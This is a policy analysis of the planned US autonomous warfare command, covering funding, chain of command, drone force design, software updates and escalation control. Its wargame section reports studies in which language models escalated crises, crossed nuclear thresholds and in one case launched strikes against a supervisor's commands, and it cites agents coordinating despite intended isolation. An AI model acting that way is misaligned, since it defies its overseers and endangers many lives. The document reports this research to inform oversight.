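| Part of the plan | Who can provide it | Position in early December 2026 |
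|---|---|---|
| Combatant command headquarters | The president, with notice to Congress | Planned for 1 October 2027 |
| Permanent commander | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | Pentagon's choice due by 7 January 2027 |
| Central direction of most drone programmes | The secretary of defense, within existing law | In force since June 2026 |
| Budget and purchasing powers like those of Special Operations Command | Probably Congress | Pentagon due to consult Congress by 31 December |
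| Most of the money | Congress | Dependent on a separate spending bill |

The deadlines come from a one-page memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November and DefenseScoop disclosed on 2 December. They also promised that by 4 December they would send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics. The October 2027 target is for "initial operational capability", when an organisation can do a basic version of its job. A large staff and a full set of subordinate units could therefore come much later.

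If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Such delegation could be extensive, since Hegseth used the June memorandum to give the portfolio manager wide control of programmes without a new law. But a secretary can delegate only the powers he has, so he cannot give AUTOWARCOM its own budget line. His successor could also withdraw the delegated powers with another memorandum.

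Congress has little time to give the command a better legal basis. It usually passes its annual defence act in December, and if the 2027 act leaves the command out, the next one will probably arrive after AUTOWARCOM's target date. Section 917 came from the Senate committee alone, so it needs the House's agreement to become law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had signalled doubts about efforts to establish the command.

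### The $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* (2026), a Russian news report that treats the money as funding for AUTOWARCOM. That amount is about 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had received before. With other drone and counter-drone spending, the request was about $74 billion, including $13.5 billion for a logistics network to supply autonomous forces under attack.

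Nearly all of the group's increase depends on a reconciliation bill, a spending measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt, and its prospects then got worse. The administration had requested $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but Rogers said in November that a bill of that size "is not going to happen". He thought a version with about $100 billion had a better chance, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

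The full drone request would take more than half of that smaller bill. If Congress cut every item in proportion, the group would still get about $15.6 billion, 69 times its earlier funding, so a large cut would not necessarily end the expansion. Congress could also move some of the money into the regular budget, as Senate appropriators did with nearly $69 billion of other requests, according to Defense Daily's *Rogers Won’t Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC*. Rogers supported moving some items.

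Delay would make the bill harder to pass. Two Republicans are competing to succeed Rogers as the committee's ranking member, a title held by the minority party's senior member. From January, a reconciliation bill would therefore need to pass a House that Republicans no longer control. The headquarters would cost little compared with the weapons, so Trump could still create AUTOWARCOM on time, but its four-star commander might have very few weapons to command.

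### Who would command the units in a theatre?

AUTOWARCOM's mission, which the Pentagon has approved, is mostly about preparing others to fight, although its title suggests that it would do the fighting. In the November memo, West and Strasiser described the mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare by bringing together the joint force and industry to build and sustain unmanned capabilities. They added that the command should "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the United States spends to destroy them. Delivering combat power could mean either supplying a regional commander with drones or launching them itself.

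Other evidence suggests that AUTOWARCOM will supply other commands rather than direct operations itself. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) concludes from Hegseth's memorandum of 30 September that AUTOWARCOM will support the existing geographic commands. West and Strasiser want combatant commanders to be able to "wield" the new systems in combat. The June memorandum gives the portfolio manager no authority over the operational use of forces, and Southern Command already has its own organisation for that purpose.

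A functional command can mostly prepare units that serve under regional commanders, as Special Operations Command does, or run its own operations across all regions, as Transportation Command does. Short-range drones that support a brigade clearly belong with the regional commander, but it is harder to decide who should direct long-range drones. If drones based in Europe attacked targets in the Middle East, two regional commanders would have a claim to direct them, and AUTOWARCOM might argue that it should direct them instead.

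Several headquarters could be involved in running a single squadron of armed drone boats in the Caribbean. The Navy's component of AUTOWARCOM might train the crews and decide how they use the boats. Southern Command's autonomous warfare command would want to send the boats after smugglers, while its existing naval headquarters might need them to protect a ship. Donovan could settle that dispute because both Southern Command headquarters work for him. But he could not order AUTOWARCOM to send him more boats or to repair his boats' software before another region's. Only the secretary of defense or the president has authority over both Donovan and AUTOWARCOM's commander.

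The same problem would be more serious in a large war. Suppose AUTOWARCOM has 6,000 long-range drones available, and the commanders in Europe and the Pacific each request 4,000. The secretary can divide the drones but needs advice on which region needs them more. AUTOWARCOM would know the weapons best but would have an interest in showing what they can do. The Joint Staff, which advises on the worldwide distribution of forces, is better placed to compare the drones with aircraft and missiles that could do the same job.

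Control of software could also blur the chain of command. Suppose AUTOWARCOM engineers send a new target-recognition program to fix a fault in drones that Indo-Pacific Command is using. The update might also change which ships the drones attack. If the regional commander cannot refuse or delay it, AUTOWARCOM can change how his forces fight without giving them an order. A workable rule might let AUTOWARCOM disable a dangerous function at once but require the regional commander's consent before an update adds targets or widens the area of attack.

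It is also unclear which weapons AUTOWARCOM would influence. Newsinfo quotes Mark Cancian of CSIS as pointing out that "drone" can mean a $500 quadcopter or the Navy's Triton, a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft. The Triton and the Air Force's planned fleet of about 1,000 unmanned combat aircraft stay with their services, although Hegseth has called the combat aircraft "autonomous fighters". The services have good reason to keep them because these aircraft have to fly with crewed ones. But if AUTOWARCOM has no authority over the most capable autonomous aircraft, it will mainly command cheap ones.

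### Limits and oversight

Even if it were clear who gives the orders, it would still be unclear who decides which limits a weapon can obey. Regional commanders can use only the settings that designers have built in, such as a cut-off after 20 minutes without contact. The portfolio manager sets safety certification standards and could require such a cut-off in every weapon. The June memorandum does not assign anyone to ask regional commanders which limits they need. If nobody asks them, companies and purchasing officials will make some of these choices by default.

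The memorandum also gives the organisation that is supposed to field weapons quickly several powers affecting outside scrutiny of them. The portfolio manager oversees operational tests and decisions on mass production, and can become the official who decides what information about the programmes is secret. Pentagon officials must coordinate with the manager before speaking to Congress about the portfolio's programmes. Each power has an ordinary administrative purpose, such as preventing contradictory testimony, but together they could make it hard for Congress to learn of a failed test unless the manager wanted to disclose it.

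Senior officials have overlapping roles too. Feinberg chairs the board that guides the portfolio manager, and as deputy secretary he may waive Directive 3000.09's senior review of autonomous weapons in urgent cases. Three of the four officials who carry out those reviews also sit on the board. They understand the technology and can raise concerns early, but they would be reviewing weapons they had helped push forward. The fourth reviewer, the under secretary for policy, is not on the board but has to coordinate policy on unmanned systems with the portfolio manager.

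AUTOWARCOM could be a useful check if its commander were willing to reject weapons that regional commanders cannot limit or recall. The published mission does not require this, and its measures of success are speed, scale and cost. The Senate can raise the issue before the command exists by asking the nominee at the confirmation hearing who would approve a software update during a war and who would be accountable for the attacks that followed.

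## Designing the force: numbers, mix and shared software

Buying more autonomous weapons strengthens a force only if its commanders can use them. If reviewers can handle attack requests from only 5,000 weapons at a time, doubling the force to 10,000 provides replacements for losses but does not allow more attacks at once. A government therefore needs to know how many weapons can act at the same time before it decides how many to buy.

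### Lanchester's square law

The best-known formula for the value of numbers in battle is the "n-square law", which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory* (Taylor, 1985) describes it as a mathematical expression of the principle of concentration, the old rule that commanders should gather their forces instead of scattering them.

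The law describes two forces that fire aimed shots at each other. One side has A weapons, each of which destroys α enemy weapons an hour. The other has B weapons, each of which destroys β. Their losses are:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Under these equations, αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is zero, the two sides wear each other down evenly and neither wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and can absorb more losses.

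Suppose a force has 10,000 weapons, each with an effectiveness of 1. Its strength is 10,000², or 100 million. If approvals or communications limit the number that can act to 5,000, its strength falls to 5,000², or 25 million, a quarter of the original. An enemy with 5,000 equally good weapons could then fight it to a draw.

This result assumes that the idle half never joins the battle, which might happen if jamming cut it off throughout. The loss is smaller if the idle weapons can replace those that the enemy destroys.

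| What the 10,000 weapons can do | Share of full strength | Size of enemy force they could match |
|---|---:|---:|
| All act at once | 100% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 act at a time, and others replace losses immediately | 75% | about 8,700 |
| 5,000 fight until the enemy destroys them, then the other 5,000 fight | 50% | about 7,100 |
| 5,000 act and the others never do | 25% | 5,000 |

The formula also assumes that a weapon keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. One-way drones attack only once, so their possible combined effect grows roughly in proportion to their number, unless the enemy's defences can handle only a limited number at a time.

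### How well the law fits real battles

According to Stymfal (2022), analysts have often used the square law as their default since 1954, when a study matched it to American losses on Iwo Jima. Stymfal retested it on that battle and found an R² of 0.99, meaning that it accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that two rival formulas also scored above 0.90, including the linear law, in which strength is proportional to numbers. Iwo Jima is therefore weak evidence for squaring the numbers.

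The law does worse on larger land battles. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records from the two Second World War battles and found that none of the basic laws fitted well or consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects both the square and the linear law for the Ardennes.

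The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against historical data, none of which established the square law. Seven of the nine used Kursk or the Ardennes, so together the tests provide less independent evidence than nine tests of different battles would. The institute adds that Lanchester did not expect the law to apply to ground combat.

Lanchester did intend the square law for air combat, which makes the findings of Horwood, MacKay and Price more damaging to it. They examined several air campaigns and found no square law at the tactical level. The effect of numbers differed between attackers and defenders. Part of the difficulty is the quality of the evidence. *Lanchester combat models* points out that continuous killing by two sides that never change their tactics is hard to record accurately, and that good records more often describe a series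 of small engagements.

Weapons that can act still matter more than weapons in storage, whichever formula is right. If strength is proportional to numbers, a force with half its weapons active has half its full strength. With an exponent of 1.5, which some analysts use as a compromise, it has about 35 per cent. The square law gives 25 per cent, which planners should treat as a sign of the direction and possible size of the loss, not as a forecast.

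Adding more active weapons does not always help. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a swarm may reach a "scaling break point", beyond which extra drones add nothing or even reduce its performance. Vehicles blocked one another at the OFFSET exercise, which was a small example of this problem.

### Cheap weapons and costly platforms

Military Times reported that Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap autonomous ones. The clearest case for the cheap weapons is the reasoning behind Replicator, which the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) sets out. Spreading combat power over many inexpensive systems makes it harder for an enemy to find and destroy, and can force the enemy to spend more on defence than the attacker spends on drones.

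An attack that costs the defender more than the attacker hasn't necessarily achieved anything. A defender who destroys a $20,000 drone with a $1 million interceptor spends 50 times as much as the attacker, but the interceptor may have saved a $1 billion ship, and the defender may soon find a gun that can destroy such drones for a few hundred dollars each.

Command limits affect the best mix because they reduce the advantage of numbers. Suppose $200 million buys either 10,000 weapons at $20,000 each or 1,000 at $200,000 each. If every weapon can act at once, the square law implies that each costly weapon must be 100 times as effective to match the cheaper force. If commanders can use only 1,000 at a time and replace losses immediately, each costly weapon needs to be only 19 times as effective. If the battle ends before replacements matter, any improvement in quality gives the costly force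 the advantage. A state with few supervisors or poor communications should therefore spend more on each weapon.

Crewed aircraft and ships also carry people who can judge a new situation when contact with headquarters fails. Protecting and recovering those people is expensive. CSIS reports that rescuing the two-person crew of an American F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. This is a strong reason to send unmanned systems on the most dangerous missions, but a weaker one to replace crewed platforms altogether. Officials presented Replicator as a supplement to crewed platforms.

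The US Navy has a similar plan for a "hybrid fleet" of traditional ships and unmanned vessels. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) why the cheap, unmanned part of the fleet has struggled to grow. Unmanned vessels competed for money with submarines and aircraft carriers and got little of it. Managers also bought one platform at a time, which made it easy to overlook sensors or software that many vessels needed. These findings date from March 2025, and the Navy has since put its robotic systems under a single purchasing executive.

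The right mix differs between theatres. Along the front in Ukraine, a small drone may have to fly only a few kilometres. In the western Pacific, it may have to cross hundreds of kilometres of sea in bad weather, which requires a larger, more expensive aircraft or a ship to carry the drone closer. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems have the range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first group of systems met the needs of Indo-Pacific Command, but it is secret and has no redacted version.

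Command limits vary by theatre too. The open ocean has fewer civilians than a town, so commanders there may be able to give broader permissions in advance, but they depend on long-distance links, which an enemy has more opportunities to jam. A mix that works in Europe could leave commanders in the Pacific with thousands of drones that cannot reach the fighting and too few people and links to direct those that can.

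### The people a large force still needs

The earlier example of a force with 10,000 vehicles needed about 1,100 supervisors, commanders and reviewers across three shifts, not counting the people who maintain the vehicles. If each vehicle needs half an hour of maintenance a day, the work takes 5,000 hours, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts. At two hours a day it takes 2,500 people, more than twice as many as direct the force. One-way drones need less repair, but workers have to store, check and transport a replacement for each one used.

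The force also needs analysts to find out how often its software was wrong. If they check recordings of 1 per cent of its 120,000 daily attack requests, and each check takes 10 minutes, the work takes 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight hours each. This small team would provide evidence that commanders and investigators could not get otherwise. The force also needs engineers to test new software and find the causes of faults.

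With half an hour of maintenance per vehicle, the total is about 1,750 people, plus test engineers, cooks, guards and drivers. This is still a small fraction of the people needed to pilot the same number of drones. But the jobs are different, so retraining surplus pilots would not be enough to fill them. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of operators, their training and the effect on other military jobs among its questions for Congress about Replicator. The Pentagon is planning the new careers but has not published an estimate of how many people a force of thousands of autonomous weapons would need.

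### Designs that age within months

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, said in September 2026 that drones sometimes become outdated before their purchase is complete, according to Ryan. The Pentagon's largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to a 2026 GAO report quoted by Air Force Times. Those programmes include complex ships and aircraft, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it shows why the Pentagon wants a separate way to buy drones.

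The useful part of a stockpile depends on how quickly designs age:

useful weapons = weapons made per month × months that a design stays useful

If a drone design stays useful for six months, a state has to make about 1,667 drones a month, or 20,000 a year, to keep 10,000 useful ones, not counting replacements for losses. If the design stays useful for five years, about 167 a month are enough. A government that buys 10,000 drones in one order and stores them may therefore find that few of them are still useful a year later.

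A state could instead pay factories to stay ready and buy drones with radios, sensors and software that are easy to replace. Idle factories cost money, though, and a state attacked without warning fights its first weeks with whatever is in storage. A sensible plan would combine a modest stockpile with contracts that let production rise quickly. Frequent design changes also require new training and tests, since commanders have to relearn what their weapons can do.

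GAO found that the Navy fixed the requirements for its two largest unmanned vessel programmes at the start, which made the programmes hard to adapt. Commercial companies build a basic version, try it with users and then revise the requirements. The commercial approach suits equipment that becomes outdated quickly, provided that every revision to an armed system is tested.

### What Replicator delivered

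Replicator missed its goal of fielding thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service, citing one former defence official, reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by then. The project's former director, T.S. Allen, also said his team had delivered hundreds and put thousands more on contract (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

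The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders have to rely on a few officials' accounts. Units cannot yet use systems that are only on contract, and delivery does not prove that a system works. Supporters argue that Replicator's greater achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. That may be true, but faster purchasing does not by itself give commanders systems they can use in battle.

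The public record does not show what each delivered system cost. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million to the project from other programmes in 2023, received $200 million for 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025. The project's successor has published even less about results. *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026) reports that the head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group called it a "critical proof of concept" but did not tell senators how many weapons it had delivered.

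According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft, some of the systems the Pentagon chose were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when they were chosen. Officials also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, although the Pentagon had hired seven companies to work on autonomy and control. Commanders might therefore have been unable to use the drones as one force even if every drone had arrived on time.

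### How orchestration software works

Suppose a headquarters orders drones to watch 50 km of road. Its orchestration software checks which drones are nearby, charged and suitably equipped. It assigns each a stretch of road, keeps their flight paths apart and combines their reports on one map. If a drone fails, the software gives its stretch to another.

The more varied a force's equipment, the more it needs shared software. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones, which CSIS argues would be ungovernable without Delta, the country's common battlefield software. If engineers had to connect each of 400 types separately to five command programs, they would need 2,000 connections. With one shared message format, they would need 405, one for each type and each program, and would have much less to repair when a supplier changed its software.

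American forces instead have a mix of separate systems. AeroVironment and Anduril each sell orchestration software for their own drones. The Army has hired separate teams, led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril, to build its next command system. CSIS notes that the Pentagon's chosen core program, Maven, began as a tool for intelligence and targeting and was not built to plan missions or manage airspace for thousands of drones. In May 2026 the Army brought major contractors together at Fort Carson to make their systems exchange data. CSIS considers this a useful workaround for a poor design.

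CSIS recommends a single orchestration layer that the government owns, private companies build and every service uses. An Army reconnaissance drone could then pass a target to a closer Navy weapon. Government ownership would also stop a company's chief executive from deciding whether the force can operate. But a company would still have practical control if only its engineers understood the program, so the government would need its own engineers and access to the code.

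### One common system or several

A common system makes joint command easier, but a fault, a bad update or an intrusion can affect every weapon that uses it. Suppose each orchestration program has a 1 per cent chance a month of a fault that disables the weapons it controls.

| | One program for 10,000 weapons | Five independent programs for 2,000 weapons each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of weapons disabled per month | 100 | 100 |
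| Chance of any fault in a month | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that faults disable the whole force | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

Using several systems therefore causes more small failures but makes a complete failure extremely unlikely. This is a good trade-off for a state that depends on its drones to hold a front, because it can get through a month without 2,000 of them more easily than a day without any.

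Separate programs work less well when every part of the force has to carry out the same order. If each program has a 98 per cent chance of passing on a recall order in time, a shared program reaches the whole force 98 per cent of the time, while five independent programs all succeed only about 90 per cent of the time. Staff would also have to compare five maps, and two programs might send drones to the same target or through the same airspace.

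Separate systems lose their advantage if their faults are not independent. Five suppliers might use the same map data, target-recognition model or cloud provider, and a fault in that shared component would affect all five. Programs may also influence one another in ways nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes large numbers of AI agents coordinating even though they were meant to be isolated.

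A compromise is to share the map and the format of orders but use different software to fly the drones and recognise targets. This resembles DARPA's "Mosaic Warfare" idea, which CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) recommends as a starting point. Sensors and weapons would be compatible, so commanders could combine them in many ways, like tiles in a mosaic.

Even a thin common layer would be a target. CNAS expects enemies to focus their attacks on the networks that connect a force. Each group of weapons should therefore have its own copy of its orders and limits. Losing the common layer would then prevent new joint tasks, but the limits on joint tasks already under way would remain in place.

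### Updates as command decisions

A software update that makes every weapon in a force better at finding targets can also make the force more dangerous to civilians. Suppose a force meets 1,000 military tankers and 5,000 civilian lorries and buses in a day. Its current software recognises 80 per cent of the tankers but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tankers. An update raises these rates to 90 and 3 per cent.

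| | Tankers accepted as targets | Civilian vehicles accepted as targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current software | 800 | 50 |
| Updated software | 900 | 150 |

An engineer could truthfully call the update a large improvement in recognition, but for the commander it means 100 more tankers and 100 more civilian vehicles a day. The supplier has no authority to decide whether to accept that exchange, because it is a decision about the use of force.

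The commander also needs tests large enough to reveal the change. If testers show the updated software 100 civilian vehicles, there is about a one-in-five chance that it will make at most one mistake and appear as safe as the old version. A test with 1,000 vehicles would almost certainly expose the difference. The tests should cover conditions in the theatre where the force will use the weapons, because software that does well on desert roads may fail in snow.

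Many updates will be too small to trigger a new senior review under Directive 3000.09, so commanders need a rule of their own. They could require approval and fresh tests for any update that might change which targets a weapon accepts, where it searches, when it refers a decision to a person or what it does when out of contact. A correction to a battery gauge could go through after a shorter check for side effects.

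Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 100 flights. If 100 drones each fly once with the update, there is a 37 per cent chance that the fault does not appear. With 300 drones, the chance falls to 5 per cent. During a staged release, two versions of the software operate at once, so the commander's display has to show which version each group is running. CSIS also calls for systematic analysis after missions, which could catch faults too rare to be likely to appear in a trial of this size.

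The strongest objection is that all this takes time. If an enemy finds a countermeasure to each version within two weeks, and approval takes ten days, the force has an effective version for only four days out of every 14. Commanders can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on standard tests and on which changes need no further permission. They should still be able to refuse an update, which requires contracts that oblige suppliers to keep the old version working.

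## Controlling escalation and stopping the fighting

A force with well-tested software and clear limits can still widen a war that its government wants to contain, or keep fighting after its government has agreed to stop. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Deliberate escalation is intended, such as when a government attacks a new kind of target to force concessions. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a drone crossing a border because its navigation failed. Inadvertent escalation follows from an action that one side intended but the other took far more seriously than expected. Limits on individual weapons do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because every weapon may work exactly as its commander wanted.

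### How obedient weapons can defeat a political aim

RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird, imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030. To help expel a Russian invasion force, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. These are ordinary military targets, but Russia's nuclear forces also rely on the networks they belong to. Leaders in Moscow could therefore conclude that NATO was preparing to destroy their nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

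Limiting how much each group of drones may destroy would not cap the total damage, just as limiting civilian deaths in each attack does not cap them over a campaign. If 20 groups may each destroy two radars an hour, Russia could lose 40 in the first hour.

The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls such targets "entangled". It finds that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on them in a conventional war, because the attacks would weaken the enemy's conventional operations. A government that forbade these attacks to avoid nuclear escalation would give up a military advantage.

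Autonomous weapons can also defeat a political aim by failing to detect an enemy's restraint. A human commander may recognise that an enemy has reduced its attacks to make room for talks. RAND's commentary warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking harder.

### A model of automated retaliation

Suppose two automated forces each answer an attack with one 1.2 times as large. If the first attack has a size of 1, then:

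size of response n = 1.2ⁿ

After 30 exchanges, the response is about 237 times as large as the first attack. The forces reach that level in half an hour if each response takes a minute, and in seven and a half days if each takes six hours.

| Response | Size compared with the first attack | Time with one-minute cycles | Time with six-hour cycles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2.1 | 4 minutes | 1 day |
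| 10 | 6.2 | 10 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 20 | 38 | 20 minutes | 5 days |
| 30 | 237 | 30 minutes | 7.5 days |

After the same number of responses, the attacks reach the same size at either speed, but slow cycles give governments time to act. With six-hour cycles, leaders have almost a day before the attacks double. With one-minute cycles, they have less than four minutes. If they needed half an hour to assemble, there would be 30 responses before their meeting started.

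Neither side has to be aggressive for this to happen. Forces programmed to match each attack exactly would follow the same curve if both overestimated the damage they had suffered by 20 per cent.

The spiral grows only if the product of the two sides' multipliers exceeds 1. If one side answers each attack with one 1.2 times as large and the other with one 0.8 times as large, the product is 0.96 and the attacks slowly shrink. One government can therefore end the spiral without the other's agreement, but it has to accept doing less damage than it suffers.

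Limited drone stocks would end the spiral only very late. Suppose the first attack uses ten one-way drones and each side starts with 10,000. Both sides can respond in full until response 32, when the side that struck first needs about 3,400 drones but has only about 2,250 left. By then the two sides have used about 17,000 drones between them. A shortage of launchers or targets would probably slow the spiral earlier. But a government about to run out of drones might turn to missiles. According to RAND's commentary, the fear of losing at machine speed is also likely to push states towards more intense fighting, possibly even nuclear use.

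Governments can also cap the number of drones a force may use in each response without a person's approval. If both sides set the cap at 50, it takes effect at response 9. If nobody approves more, the two sides use about 1,300 drones by response 30, compared with about 14,200 without a cap. The cap works even if only one side adopts it, because the other side's responses then level off at 60 drones, which is 1.2 times 50. But the capped side would be slow to answer a real offensive. It could reduce this risk by capping only its strikes on the enemy and exempting its defences against incoming drones.

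Financial exchanges use a similar safeguard. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears that military AI could cause comparable "flash wars". However, rival armies have no shared operator who can halt both sides, as an exchange can halt all trading in a contract.

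People escalate too, even when they try to respond in kind. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by more than a third each turn on average, because people underestimate the force they apply. An accurate machine might match an attack more closely than a person would.

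But people can also abandon a rule when they see what following it would lead to. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to attack any Soviet missile site in Cuba that shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. When a site shot one down and killed the pilot, Kennedy chose to wait, whereas an automated force would have carried out the plan. The Soviet leader agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles.

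### Evidence from wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes one of the few public wargames about autonomous forces themselves. Human players managed a conventional conflict with crewed and uncrewed systems and chose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

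Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Such a threat can be credible because a leader who hands decisions to machines is less able to hold back. But the leader loses some of that ability during a crisis, when the other side may be about to compromise. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their defence policies to look tough and program them into their drones. One border violation then sets off an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, and so on, while any leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak. The scenario is speculative, but its first step, using automated weapons to show resolve, also occurred in RAND's game.

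The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, though allies might not see the replacement of crewed systems as a weaker commitment to defend them. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that planners must now consider people deterring machines, machines deterring people and machines deterring one another. An autonomous weapon cannot feel fear, however, and a threat affects it only if its designers programmed it to take such threats into account, so the people to deter are still those who set its limits.

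One game can show that a route to escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is. Human players cannot act at machine speed, so someone has to decide how the simulated machines behave and how fast they act. The escalation may partly reflect those choices. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games at the operational and strategic levels.

Newer games have mostly put language models in the place of national leaders. They test what a model might decide or recommend at the top of a government, not how a swarm behaves after launch. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises with more than 300 turns. All three readily crossed nuclear thresholds, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a separate study of whether a model's language can make it more restrained.

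These results fit earlier ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models controlled eight countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of the game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, which reported cases of models launching nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands and found that stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

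However, models differ a great deal, so a result for one may not apply to another. In one comparison, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could come from the model, its instructions or the design of the game.

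The language-model games are relevant to the AI agents that the Pentagon plans to use in headquarters. They are much weaker evidence about a drone that only searches a road for tankers, because its software has no role in decisions about starting a nuclear war.

### When the losses are machines

Some analysts expect uncrewed forces to reduce escalation, because a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a machine than when it loses a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

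Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals the same crisis in four wargames but varied whether the enemy had shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Participants showed more restraint after losing a drone. Because the games held other circumstances constant, they are better evidence than a single crisis, but they tested the loss of remotely piloted aircraft, not a battle between large autonomous forces.

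The same restraint may lead states to take more risks. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes offensive war politically easier. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between major powers, any of which could escalate. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, and losing a drone has a 1 per cent chance. Losing ten drones instead of one crewed aircraft would then raise the chance of war from 5 to almost 10 per cent.

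Crewed systems may have seemed to deter better in RAND's game because an enemy who expects no retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason to leave it alone. This argument covers only the losses of the side using the drone. If an autonomous drone kills 50 people, its lack of a crew will do little to calm the victims' government.

### Decisions that political leaders keep

Governments commonly reserve some decisions for their most senior leaders because the consequences could change the whole war. The table lists typical examples and the difficulty of turning each into a limit that weapons can follow.

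| Decision | Why leaders keep it | Difficulty in a large autonomous force |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | It could destroy the state itself | Automated warnings could still mislead the person who decides |
| Fighting in a new country or area | It can bring new enemies into the war | A boundary on a map works only while navigation does |
| Attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, command posts or warning radars | The enemy may expect a nuclear first strike | Ordinary forces may use the same equipment |
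| Attacking an enemy's leaders | Nobody may be left who can order a ceasefire | Leaders move and may share a building with military staff |
| Beginning or ending a campaign | It commits or releases the whole force | Some weapons may not receive the order to stop |

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover conventional attacks that might lead to nuclear use. Security experts from both countries have called for agreed limits on AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

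Geographic limits have a long history. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Washington allowed General Douglas MacArthur to bomb only the Korean ends of the Yalu River bridges to China. An autonomous weapon with working navigation could keep to such a line more exactly than a bomber crew, which can make this part of political control easier.

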